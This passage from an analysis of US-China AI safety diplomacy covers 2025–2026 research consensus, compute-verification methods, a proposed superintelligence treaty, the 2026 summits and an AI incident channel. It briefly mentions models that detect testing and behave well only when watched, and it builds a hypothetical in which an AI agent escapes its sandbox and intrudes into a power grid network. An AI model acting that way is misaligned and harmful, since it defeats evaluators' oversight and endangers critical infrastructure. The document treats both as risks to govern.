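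Bucknall and colleagues examined the risks of cooperation in each area but not the benefits, which is an important limitation of the test. A standard may be safe to share because it changes little, while a reliable training method might prevent a disaster, so governments that look only at the risks will tend to share the least valuable work. In the earlier race model, each country loses 10 in a catastrophe. A method that cut the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 20% would therefore be worth 1 to the country that gave it away, as much as it could gain by racing.

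### From one Singapore meeting to the next

Researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting paper, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling those systems after release. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", such as some verification methods, risk evaluations and risk management standards, in which competitors would benefit from sharing their work. The paper compares this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. The comparison is imperfect because the United States and China,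 unlike the aircraft makers, may worry that a rival will use safer technology against them.

Scientists met again in May 2026 and revised the list. They added a fourth area, society's resilience to AI accidents and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. They also paid much more attention to AI agents and to models that can tell when someone is testing them. Such a model may behave well only during the test, so a shared evaluation could give both countries false confidence. Open-weight models were another priority, since nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. This especially matters for cooperation with China, whose leading developers release the weights of many of their best models.

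More Chinese companies took part the second time. The contributors in 2025 included people from Chinese universities and public laboratories, but none from China's largest AI companies. The 2026 list includes people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but nobody from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

The participants agreed on what to study, but their agreement binds no company or government. Still, some of their proposals would be easy to share. One is for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. This would make a biological attack harder whichever country's AI the attacker used, without revealing anything about either country's models.

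### China's rules and company promises

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also describes China's growing body of safety rules in detail. Since August 2023, developers of public AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A national standard from 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk to test for. Most of these rules deal with content, discrimination and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

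Official concern has since widened. In February 2025 the Chinese government's emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published that September, discusses weapons of mass destruction and makes preventing loss of control a principle of AI governance. The framework isn't binding, but American negotiators can point to it as a Chinese document that names the dangers they most want to discuss.

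In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also pledged to test their models before release and throughout their use. Companies updated these pledges in July 2025 at a meeting convened by the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in other countries. Five more companies signed, and the new version called for more attention to the misuse of AI in "frontier fields".

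The nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese plan the same month. It sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable danger. As a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protections and oversight. Crossing a red line could stop further development or release. In biology, one red line is making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the plan names public tests to measure this. Leading American developers also tie precautions to dangerous abilities, so the two countries have a reasonable basis for a common standard.

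American practice relies more on disclosure. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law is similar but allows 72 hours. There is no comprehensive federal law. The Chinese government reviews models before release, but outsiders may learn little about catastrophic risks. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and skill at cyberattacks without publishing the results.

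Neither system would satisfy a suspicious rival. An American official can't tell from a Chinese company's pledge how its latest model performed, and Beijing can't tell from a published Californian plan whether the company followed it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the United States, China and the European Union all rely partly on developers' reports on their own systems, which can't replace outside checks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mainly Chinese group, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

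### Finding and counting the chips

Checks become much more important if the governments promise to limit what they build. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States might pause frontier development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes the exchange as an example of the assurance problem.

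Scher and Thiergart ask how the two governments could check each other's promises if each were willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They start with AI chips because frontier training needs thousands of them and few factories can make them.

**Declaring data centres.** Each government would keep a register of its large data centres and the chips in each, and update it whenever chips moved or changed owners. Scher and Thiergart think a register could be ready in less than a year. Its main weakness is that a government can leave out data centres or chips. The government may also not know about some chips, such as the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably brought into China.

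**Counting chips.** Inspectors needn't count every chip at a declared site. Suppose that 1% of the chips on the register have gone missing. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

This works well for chips that someone has moved out of a declared data centre, but it can't detect chips that were never on the register. For new chips, inspectors could start counting at the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Older chips are much harder to trace because nobody has kept a central record of them.

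*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as possible now, but they take a lot of labour, and an operator could move chips or change what they run between visits. Cameras and tamper-evident seals would help. China already accepts international inspections of its civil nuclear industry. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests this as a precedent but notes that Chinese regulators often lack independence.

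Inspectors may be able to check some chips without travelling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video tours in which an auditor directs the camera, and asking the owner to return particular chips at short notice. Another method is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

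The timing method fails if the owner copies the chip's secret digital key to a device near the server. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips protect their keys well enough against a government. In 2024 they estimated that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. Replacing most of the chips already in use would take even longer.

Undeclared data centres are the biggest gap in verification. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have capacity for more than 10 megawatts, so a site of this size wouldn't stand out. Twenty such sites could share a training run that would otherwise need 100,000 chips in one place. Splitting the work might raise the cost by, say, 30%, but a government determined to cheat could afford that.

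### Checking what the chips do

Even a complete count of the chips wouldn't show whether they were being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. A data centre's operator would therefore have to account for how its computing time was used.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, giving it 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the operator shows that 90% of this time went to serving customers. At 40% of the chips' top speed, the remaining 720,000 hours are enough for a training run of about $10^{24}$ operations, or roughly a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's. If the limit were set at that level, accounting for 90% of the time wouldn't rule out a run that reached it.

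Inspectors also have to check that the account is true. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one design, in which devices on the network cables record the data going into and out of the chips. The operator commits to these records before the inspectors pick a random sample. The inspectors then examine the sample on computers with no outside connection, where they can repeat the calculations and compare the results. Because the operator can't predict which records will be picked, large-scale false reporting would be risky.

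The hard part is building a computer that both governments trust. China would worry about a hidden weakness in an American chip, and the United States would worry about Chinese engineers learning how its best models work. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that would let one side prove it had run agreed code on its private data while revealing only the result. These methods would protect secrets better than letting foreign inspectors read the code.

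Another approach is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. A group producing 100,000 tokens of text a second, at 4 bytes each, would need to send only 0.4 megabytes a second. In ordinary training across many groups, however, each group has to send out its proposed adjustments to the model at every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes. Over an outside link carrying 10 megabytes a second, sending them once would take more than five hours.

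The limit would leave the chips useful for serving customers, and engineers could probably introduce it with small changes to existing equipment. But new training methods may need to exchange much less data, which would weaken the limit. The limit would also be less effective against reinforcement learning, in which the chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do when serving customers.

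A more ambitious plan is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could check whether the chip was doing the work its owner had declared. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, if inspectors could find them.

**Whistleblowers.** Employees can reveal what no device would catch, such as a secret data centre or a false entry in the register. Interviews and protected reporting channels could start soon and have worked in other fields. But only a few people may know about a secret project, and reporting it to a foreign rival would put them at serious personal risk. A government could also try to discredit an honest witness or send a false one.

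Using several methods together helps, but less than it would if they failed independently. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time. In practice, an undeclared chip escapes the count, the inspection and the check on its use, which leaves employees and intelligence agencies to find it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors needed a way to tell them apart by their warheads. No comparable measurement can show that an AI model is harmless. The objection is strong against a treaty that simply requires AI to be safe, but weaker against a limit on compute, because chips are physical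 objects that inspectors can count.

Any agreement would therefore need promises that someone can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into such claims. For example, "this model is safe" is too vague, whereas "this data centre trained no model above the limit in June" can be true or false. The group includes researchers from China, Britain and the United States, among them Jeffrey Ding, who compiled the 2018 index. They describe the available methods as varying in maturity and call for more research and testing.

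### Who gives up more

Even with perfect verification, the two governments would have to agree on a limit, and their unequal compute makes that difficult. Suppose the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, in line with their estimated shares of what the world has added since 2022. If both accept a cap of 10 units, the United States gives up 62 and China gives up nothing, so Washington has reason to reject the cap. If both instead cut their compute in half, to 36 and 5 units, the American lead stays at about seven to one. Beijing has reason to reject that cut because it would lock in China's disadvantage.

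A limit on the size of each training run would be easier for the United States to accept, because it could still use its extra chips to serve more people and run more AI agents. The United States might want something in return, such as secure supplies of Chinese minerals or a limit on China's own chip production. Chinese data would be poor compensation, because a country that has agreed to train smaller models needs less data. Trading chips for data therefore makes even less sense under such a treaty than without one.

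The United States could also refuse to negotiate. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that cooperation might be unnecessary for a while if export controls and strong security kept the most advanced AI inside the country, where American law could regulate it. Concentrating chips in fewer countries would also make a later treaty easier to verify. But this plan requires a long lead, and Chinese developers have been only months behind.

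Scher and Thiergart also imagine a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. In early 2026, an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the Americans will use it to develop far more powerful AI, and threatens war unless they stop. To avoid war, the two countries sign a mostly one-sided agreement in which China checks that American development is moving slowly. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

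In this story, the country with fewer chips receives the compensation, even though the other country accepts most of the limits. The United States agrees because the alternative may be nuclear war. That is a plausible reason for the stronger side to accept a deal, but the story is a poor model for diplomats. A threat of war could start one by mistake, and a government that signed under threat would have a strong reason to cheat.

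The story also portrays China as too passive. No system of that kind existed in early 2026, and Chinese developers had models close to the best American ones. The United States would therefore need to check China's work almost as closely as China checked its own. American inspectors might need wider access, because so much of China's compute is smuggled or otherwise hidden.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

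In November 2025, researchers at MIRI, who think superintelligence could cause human extinction, made a much more demanding proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The coalition would ban new training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and would have to approve and monitor those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. People could carry out smaller runs freely.

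The formula $6ND$ and Epoch AI's estimates for the newer models show how strict this limit is:

| Model | Training operations | A new run of this size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ | Needs approval |
| Chinchilla | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | Needs approval |
| Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | Banned |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ | Banned |
| Grok 4 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | Banned |

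Even the fairly small Olmo 3 would be slightly over the limit. Developers in both countries would have to cut their training compute, but some American ones would have to cut much more. The developer of Kimi K2 Thinking would need to reduce its compute by a factor of about 4, and the developer of Grok 4 by a factor of 500. People could keep using existing models, so the United States would still benefit from having more chips.

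Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take about 18 days to reach the amount of computation that needs approval and five years to reach the amount that is banned. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, secure devices on the chips might allow fewer visits.

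Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their proposal. The world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, inspections could leak secrets, and the powers needed for enforcement could help authoritarian governments. The United States would also give up its technological lead. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They also argue that an American pause alone would achieve little, since a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller will find the drawbacks too great, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown any willingness to accept them.

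A compute limit that is safe today might not be safe in five years, because algorithms are becoming more efficient. The proposal therefore restricts some research on AI algorithms too. These restrictions would be far harder to verify than a limit on chips, because researchers can develop ideas with little or no hardware. The coalition would rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers to verify them, and they could also stop useful work that has nothing to do with superintelligence.

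Enforcement could be dangerous. The coalition could impose sanctions on a country that refused to join, and disrupt its AI development if necessary. Sabotaging a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of conflict the agreement is meant to prevent.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, and they propose building up to it in stages. This would suit the present state of verification, because governments could set up registers and allow some inspections while engineers worked on better ways to check how chips are used. Each side could also see how the other behaved before giving up more. But AI might advance faster than the negotiations, and governments will have more chips to find the longer they wait.

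Narrower rules might be easier to agree on. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. Governments would still have to decide who supervises the auditors. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), another mainly Chinese publication, calls for a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls for leaving less room for cooperation. Scher and colleagues would instead start with a council of the United States and China, because a small group can change the rules faster. Beijing might welcome an equal seat on that council. But in return it would have to help restrict chip exports to other countries, including the developing countries it has promised to help with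 AI.

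## 2026: summits, a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents

The official talks on AI that stalled after Geneva resumed in 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in a single year, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pointed out in a speech summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). By early December the two governments had set up an official dialogue on AI, promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and reached a spoken understanding about military AI, but neither had accepted any limit on what it could build.

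### From Beijing to New York

Several prominent Chinese figures called for talks before Trump's visit. Concordia AI reports that in January Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences urged the two countries to resume the official dialogue, and that in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Just before the summit, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, listed AI safety and climate change as challenges the two countries share.

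Bessent announced that the governments would work on a protocol to keep non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, from misusing AI. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to "launch an intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to Malay Mail (2026). In the remarks reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo mentioned the dialogue but not the protocol. The governments also did not mention the protocol in what they published about AI in September.

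Neither government has explained why, although their interests are closest on this danger. One likely difficulty is that a serious protocol would have to deal with open-weight models, and any restrictions on those would affect China's leading developers more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

In July MacCarthy and Schonander recommended limiting the new dialogue to exchanges between experts on technical methods for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI. They would leave out export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. This would avoid the quarrels that spoiled the Geneva talks, but it would also rule out discussing the release of open-weight models, on which much of the misuse problem depends.

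That same month China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body it had proposed a year earlier. This gave Beijing its own forum for discussing AI rules with other countries before it agreed on the details of a dialogue with Washington.

Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Their trade talks covered AI as well as tariffs and investment. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as calling the meeting the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". That is correct, but some reports left out the qualification, which matters because the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva more than two years earlier.

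Diplomats and a security official led the talks in Geneva, but trade officials handled AI in New York. These officials meet often (this was their eighth round) and have their presidents' attention, so AI is less likely to drop off the agenda for two years again. But they also bargain over tariffs and market access, which makes it tempting to demand trade concessions in return for safety measures. Technical experts may also have less influence in such meetings.

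### The two September texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, although his officials had just been discussing some, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

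The summit seemed at first to have ended without a formal agreement on AI. Late on the night of 25 September the White House published a fact sheet, and China released its own list of outcomes the next day. AI comes seventh of the eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), after drug enforcement and before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both governments, which are nearly identical:

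| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
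| Warnings | An agreement to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish a channel for "AI incidents" |

Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they evidently counted the New York talks as the first.

The difference in names could affect which incidents the channel covers. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump prefers that term because he dislikes the term "AI". But the Chinese text uses "AI" every time and doesn't mention any agreement about terms. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, which is what MIRI's proposed treaty would forbid. An "SI incident" in that sense would be very rare or might never have happened, whereas in Trump's sense it could involve any chatbot.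 The Chinese wording supports the broader reading, and American officials seem to intend it too, but officials shouldn't have to guess what an emergency channel covers.

Neither passage names anyone to lead the dialogue, sets an agenda or gives a schedule after November. Both also leave out model testing, military AI, chip controls and the accusations that Chinese companies copied American models. The Chinese list adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but doesn't connect this with AI. If an autonomous drone caused a clash at sea, officers would need to know in advance whether to use the military line, the AI channel or both.

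### Two governments and the United Nations

At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that the new arrangement reflected American thinking more than Chinese. China had favoured broad international cooperation, including ethical rules and procedures for keeping AI under human control, while Washington preferred a narrower approach centred on safety and on warnings between particular parties. The journalist asked Guo whether China was changing its position. Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly, according to *China's Foreign Ministry on the China–US AI Dialogue Mechanism* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

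The journalist had a point about the form of the agreement, but China gave up little by accepting it, because a bilateral channel doesn't prevent Beijing from seeking wider rules through the UN or the World AI Cooperation Organization. Unlike talks with Washington, both offer China the support of developing countries that want access to AI and have little say over how companies build it. Neither body can do much about the most capable American models unless the United States takes part, and Trump's opposition to global rules makes that unlikely.

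The UN Security Council also held a session on AI in September. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can impose obligations on every member state. But China and the United States each have a veto, so any binding decision on AI would need both to support it or abstain. The bilateral dialogue is therefore hard to avoid, even for a government that would rather work through the UN.

### Did the November round take place?

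Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The dialogue would also help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for cooperation in fields including science and technology. Phoenix Television's *Bessent: US to Focus on "Super Intelligence" in Talks with China During APEC* (2026), a Chinese-language report, indicates that the Americans hoped to build the incident channel together with China, which suggests that it did not yet exist six weeks after the September announcement.

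Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump also said they had talked about superintelligence, but he didn't define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

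It is less clear whether the SI Dialogue itself met. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session in November, named the delegations or published any results. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. There is no public sign that the two sides exchanged testing methods, which was the most useful item on Bessent's list. The presidents did agree to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That plan could include AI, but the phrase covers the whole relationship.

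### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel partly resembles the Cold War "red telephone", to which some people have compared it. Leaders in Washington and Moscow would usually have known if one of them had launched a missile, but a private company may be the first to notice that something has gone wrong with AI, and its government may know nothing about it. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* makes a similar point about AI diplomacy in general. Arms control dealt mainly with states that threatened each other, whereas AI also involves dangers from criminals, models that don't do what their developers intended, and many competing companies.

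A working channel would need at least five things, and the governments have published very little about any of them:

| Requirement | Purpose | Public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | Tells officials which events are relevant | Only the terms "SI incidents" and "AI incidents" |
| A threshold for warning | Keeps minor faults from burying urgent messages | Bessent's statement that it is for serious incidents involving a country's own models |
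| Named staff | Lets a message reach someone who can act on it at any hour | No names or offices announced |
| Protection of secrets | Lets each side send useful details without exposing its models or weak points | No rules announced |
| A duty to reply | Prevents one side from leaving the other to guess | No deadline or promise announced |

Berkowitz noticed the first two gaps as soon as the White House published its fact sheet. Some secrecy would be reasonable, since publishing the names of duty officers or the exact threshold could help an attacker. But there is little reason to keep a basic definition secret, because companies need one to know what to report to their own governments.

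The duty to reply matters because a line is of little use if one side refuses to answer it during a dispute, when it is most needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Regular test messages and exercises would be a simple way to start one, and would also show whether the other side responds.

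### A breach at a power company

Suppose an American company is using an AI agent to look for security flaws in its own software. The agent gets out of its test environment, finds a way into the network of a power company in Guangdong, copies some passwords and spreads to 40 computers. It doesn't switch anything off. Chinese engineers notice the intrusion and trace it to servers in Virginia.

From Guangdong, this would look very much like an American intelligence operation preparing to sabotage the grid. A speaker at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns about this kind of misunderstanding. China might respond, for example, by breaking into an American power company to show that it could do the same.

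An international channel depends on domestic reporting rules, because the American government can send a warning only if it knows what has happened. The company might not notice the incident for days, and might then prefer to keep quiet. Its duty to report would depend largely on state law, and even under California's 24-hour rule it could argue that copied passwords put nobody's life in imminent danger.

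Once officials in Washington do know, they have to decide whether the breach qualifies as an "incident". If the term requires damage, the breach doesn't qualify, because the power stayed on. A definition that covers any unauthorised access by an AI agent would cover the breach, but it would also cover an agent that broke into a restaurant's booking system. A reasonable threshold might be access to electricity, water, hospitals, banks or military networks, whether or not the agent caused damage.

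The American duty officer would then tell a named counterpart in Beijing when the agent got in, which servers it was using and how to block it. The officer should also say that the agent wasn't acting for the government. The agent's own record of its actions is the best evidence, but sharing it might reveal how the company's model works and which flaw the agent used. China might not want to confirm which of its computers were vulnerable. The two sides could agree beforehand on a short standard message that leaves out these details.

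Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government caught spying could blame a runaway AI. Suppose that Chinese officials initially think there is a 30% chance that the breach was an accident. They expect Washington to send a warning 90% of the time after a real accident, and to send a false one 20% of the time after a deliberate attack. When a warning arrives, the probability of an accident becomes

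$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 66\%.$$

This is a big improvement, though still not very reassuring if the target is a power grid. If the message included hard-to-fake evidence, so that Beijing expected a false warning only 2% of the time, the probability would rise to about 95%. Withholding such evidence to protect secrets therefore makes the message less believable.

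If both sides expect the channel to work, the absence of a warning makes an accident seem less likely. With the original numbers, the probability that the incident was an accident falls from 30% to about 5% when no warning arrives. That would be misleading if Washington was silent only because the company hadn't told it. In such a crisis, the channel could be worse than no channel at all unless companies report quickly or each government can use the line to ask questions as well as send warnings. China should be able to ask "is this yours?", and the United States should have to answer within, say, two hours, even if only to say that it doesn't know yet.

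The case would be harder if a criminal in a third country had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack an American hospital. Bessent spoke of each nation warning the other about its own models, but Beijing would have no way of knowing about this attack, and the developers couldn't shut the model down. Washington would have the information to share. A channel meant to reduce misuse by third parties would therefore need to cover attacks that either side discovers, whoever made the model.

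### Keeping people in military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in several ways: that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved.

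The first rule would cover even a small drone choosing which way to turn, while the others would leave both countries free to automate anything they didn't consider major, perhaps including a single strike. No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), so outsiders can't check which version the presidents meant. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

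Even a written rule would need to define "involved". Suppose an AI system proposes 1,200 targets during a ten-hour shift and one officer has to approve each one. That leaves 30 seconds per target, probably too little to do much more than trust the machine. The officer has been involved in every decision, but the AI has made most of them. A more useful rule would specify what the person must know, how much time they must have, and whether they can stop an attack after it starts.

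Some weapons also have to act faster than a person can. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so both navies would probably want an exception for them. Drones raise a harder problem, because an enemy will try to jam the radio link through which a person gives approval. If a drone calls off its attack when it loses the link, jamming becomes an easy defence, but if it continues without approval, people lose control in the kind of battle where mistakes are most dangerous.

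Checking compliance would be harder still. A drone that waits for approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update. Inspectors would have to examine military software, which neither country is likely to allow. A force that doesn't have to wait for human approval may be able to shoot first, so Bessent was too optimistic when he said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

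Still, the understanding could be a useful starting point. A separate paper from Tsinghua's security centre suggests that scholars and retired officers could work on risk assessment and decision-making in a crisis until the governments are ready to negotiate. The scholars and officers could begin by listing the decisions that both armed forces already reserve for people, which would reveal much less than an inspection.

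### Talks under pressure

At the same APEC gathering in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government can reject global rules and still agree on a few guardrails with its main rival, so Trump's position isn't strictly contradictory. But he had also been reluctant to accept guardrails in September, so Chinese officials may reasonably wonder how long an American promise would last.

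Chips remained the main grievance on the Chinese side. Xi wanted looser controls, but three days before he met Trump, the Commerce Department announced its new rule on rented computing power, which took effect on the day of the meeting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting was friendly, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

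The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a journalist asked about it on 16 November, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI (translated from Zeng (2026), *Foreign Ministry: China and the US Remain in Communication About the Leaders' Meeting*). Two months earlier, barely two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. This makes sharing tests of dangerous abilities even more awkward, because the accused companies are the likely recipients.

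American officials tend to see such pressure as compatible with the talks, or even as the reason they work. They think Beijing takes part because the United States leads in AI, and would be less interested in American proposals if it were ahead. Bessent also argued after Shenzhen that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. The argument has some support from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with a bigger margin can take more care. However, a long lead gives the follower a reason to talk only if it expects to gain from talking, and it could also put its effort into catching up.

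Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group thinks pressure undermines the talks. After Anthropic supported both tighter controls and deeper engagement on safety in a policy memo, Triolo objected that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes will make technical dialogue "harder, not easier", according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. If their government keeps hearing such accusations, Chinese engineers may find it risky to tell American colleagues about dangerous flaws in their models.

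The events of 2026 support part of each view. Beijing didn't cancel the Washington summit over the copying accusations or the Shenzhen meeting over the chip rule, so pressure hasn't stopped the two sides from meeting. But China had other reasons to attend, including tariff cuts and a trade truce, and it was hosting the Shenzhen meeting. The agreements so far have also required both sides to give up almost nothing. Triolo's concern is about technical cooperation that requires openness, and there has been too little of that cooperation to tell whether he is right.

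Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Washington consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. The chips already on offer are unlikely to be enough, since Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200. A better offer would have to include newer designs such as Nvidia's B30A, which Washington hasn't agreed to release, but those would do more to shrink the lead that Bessent wants to protect.
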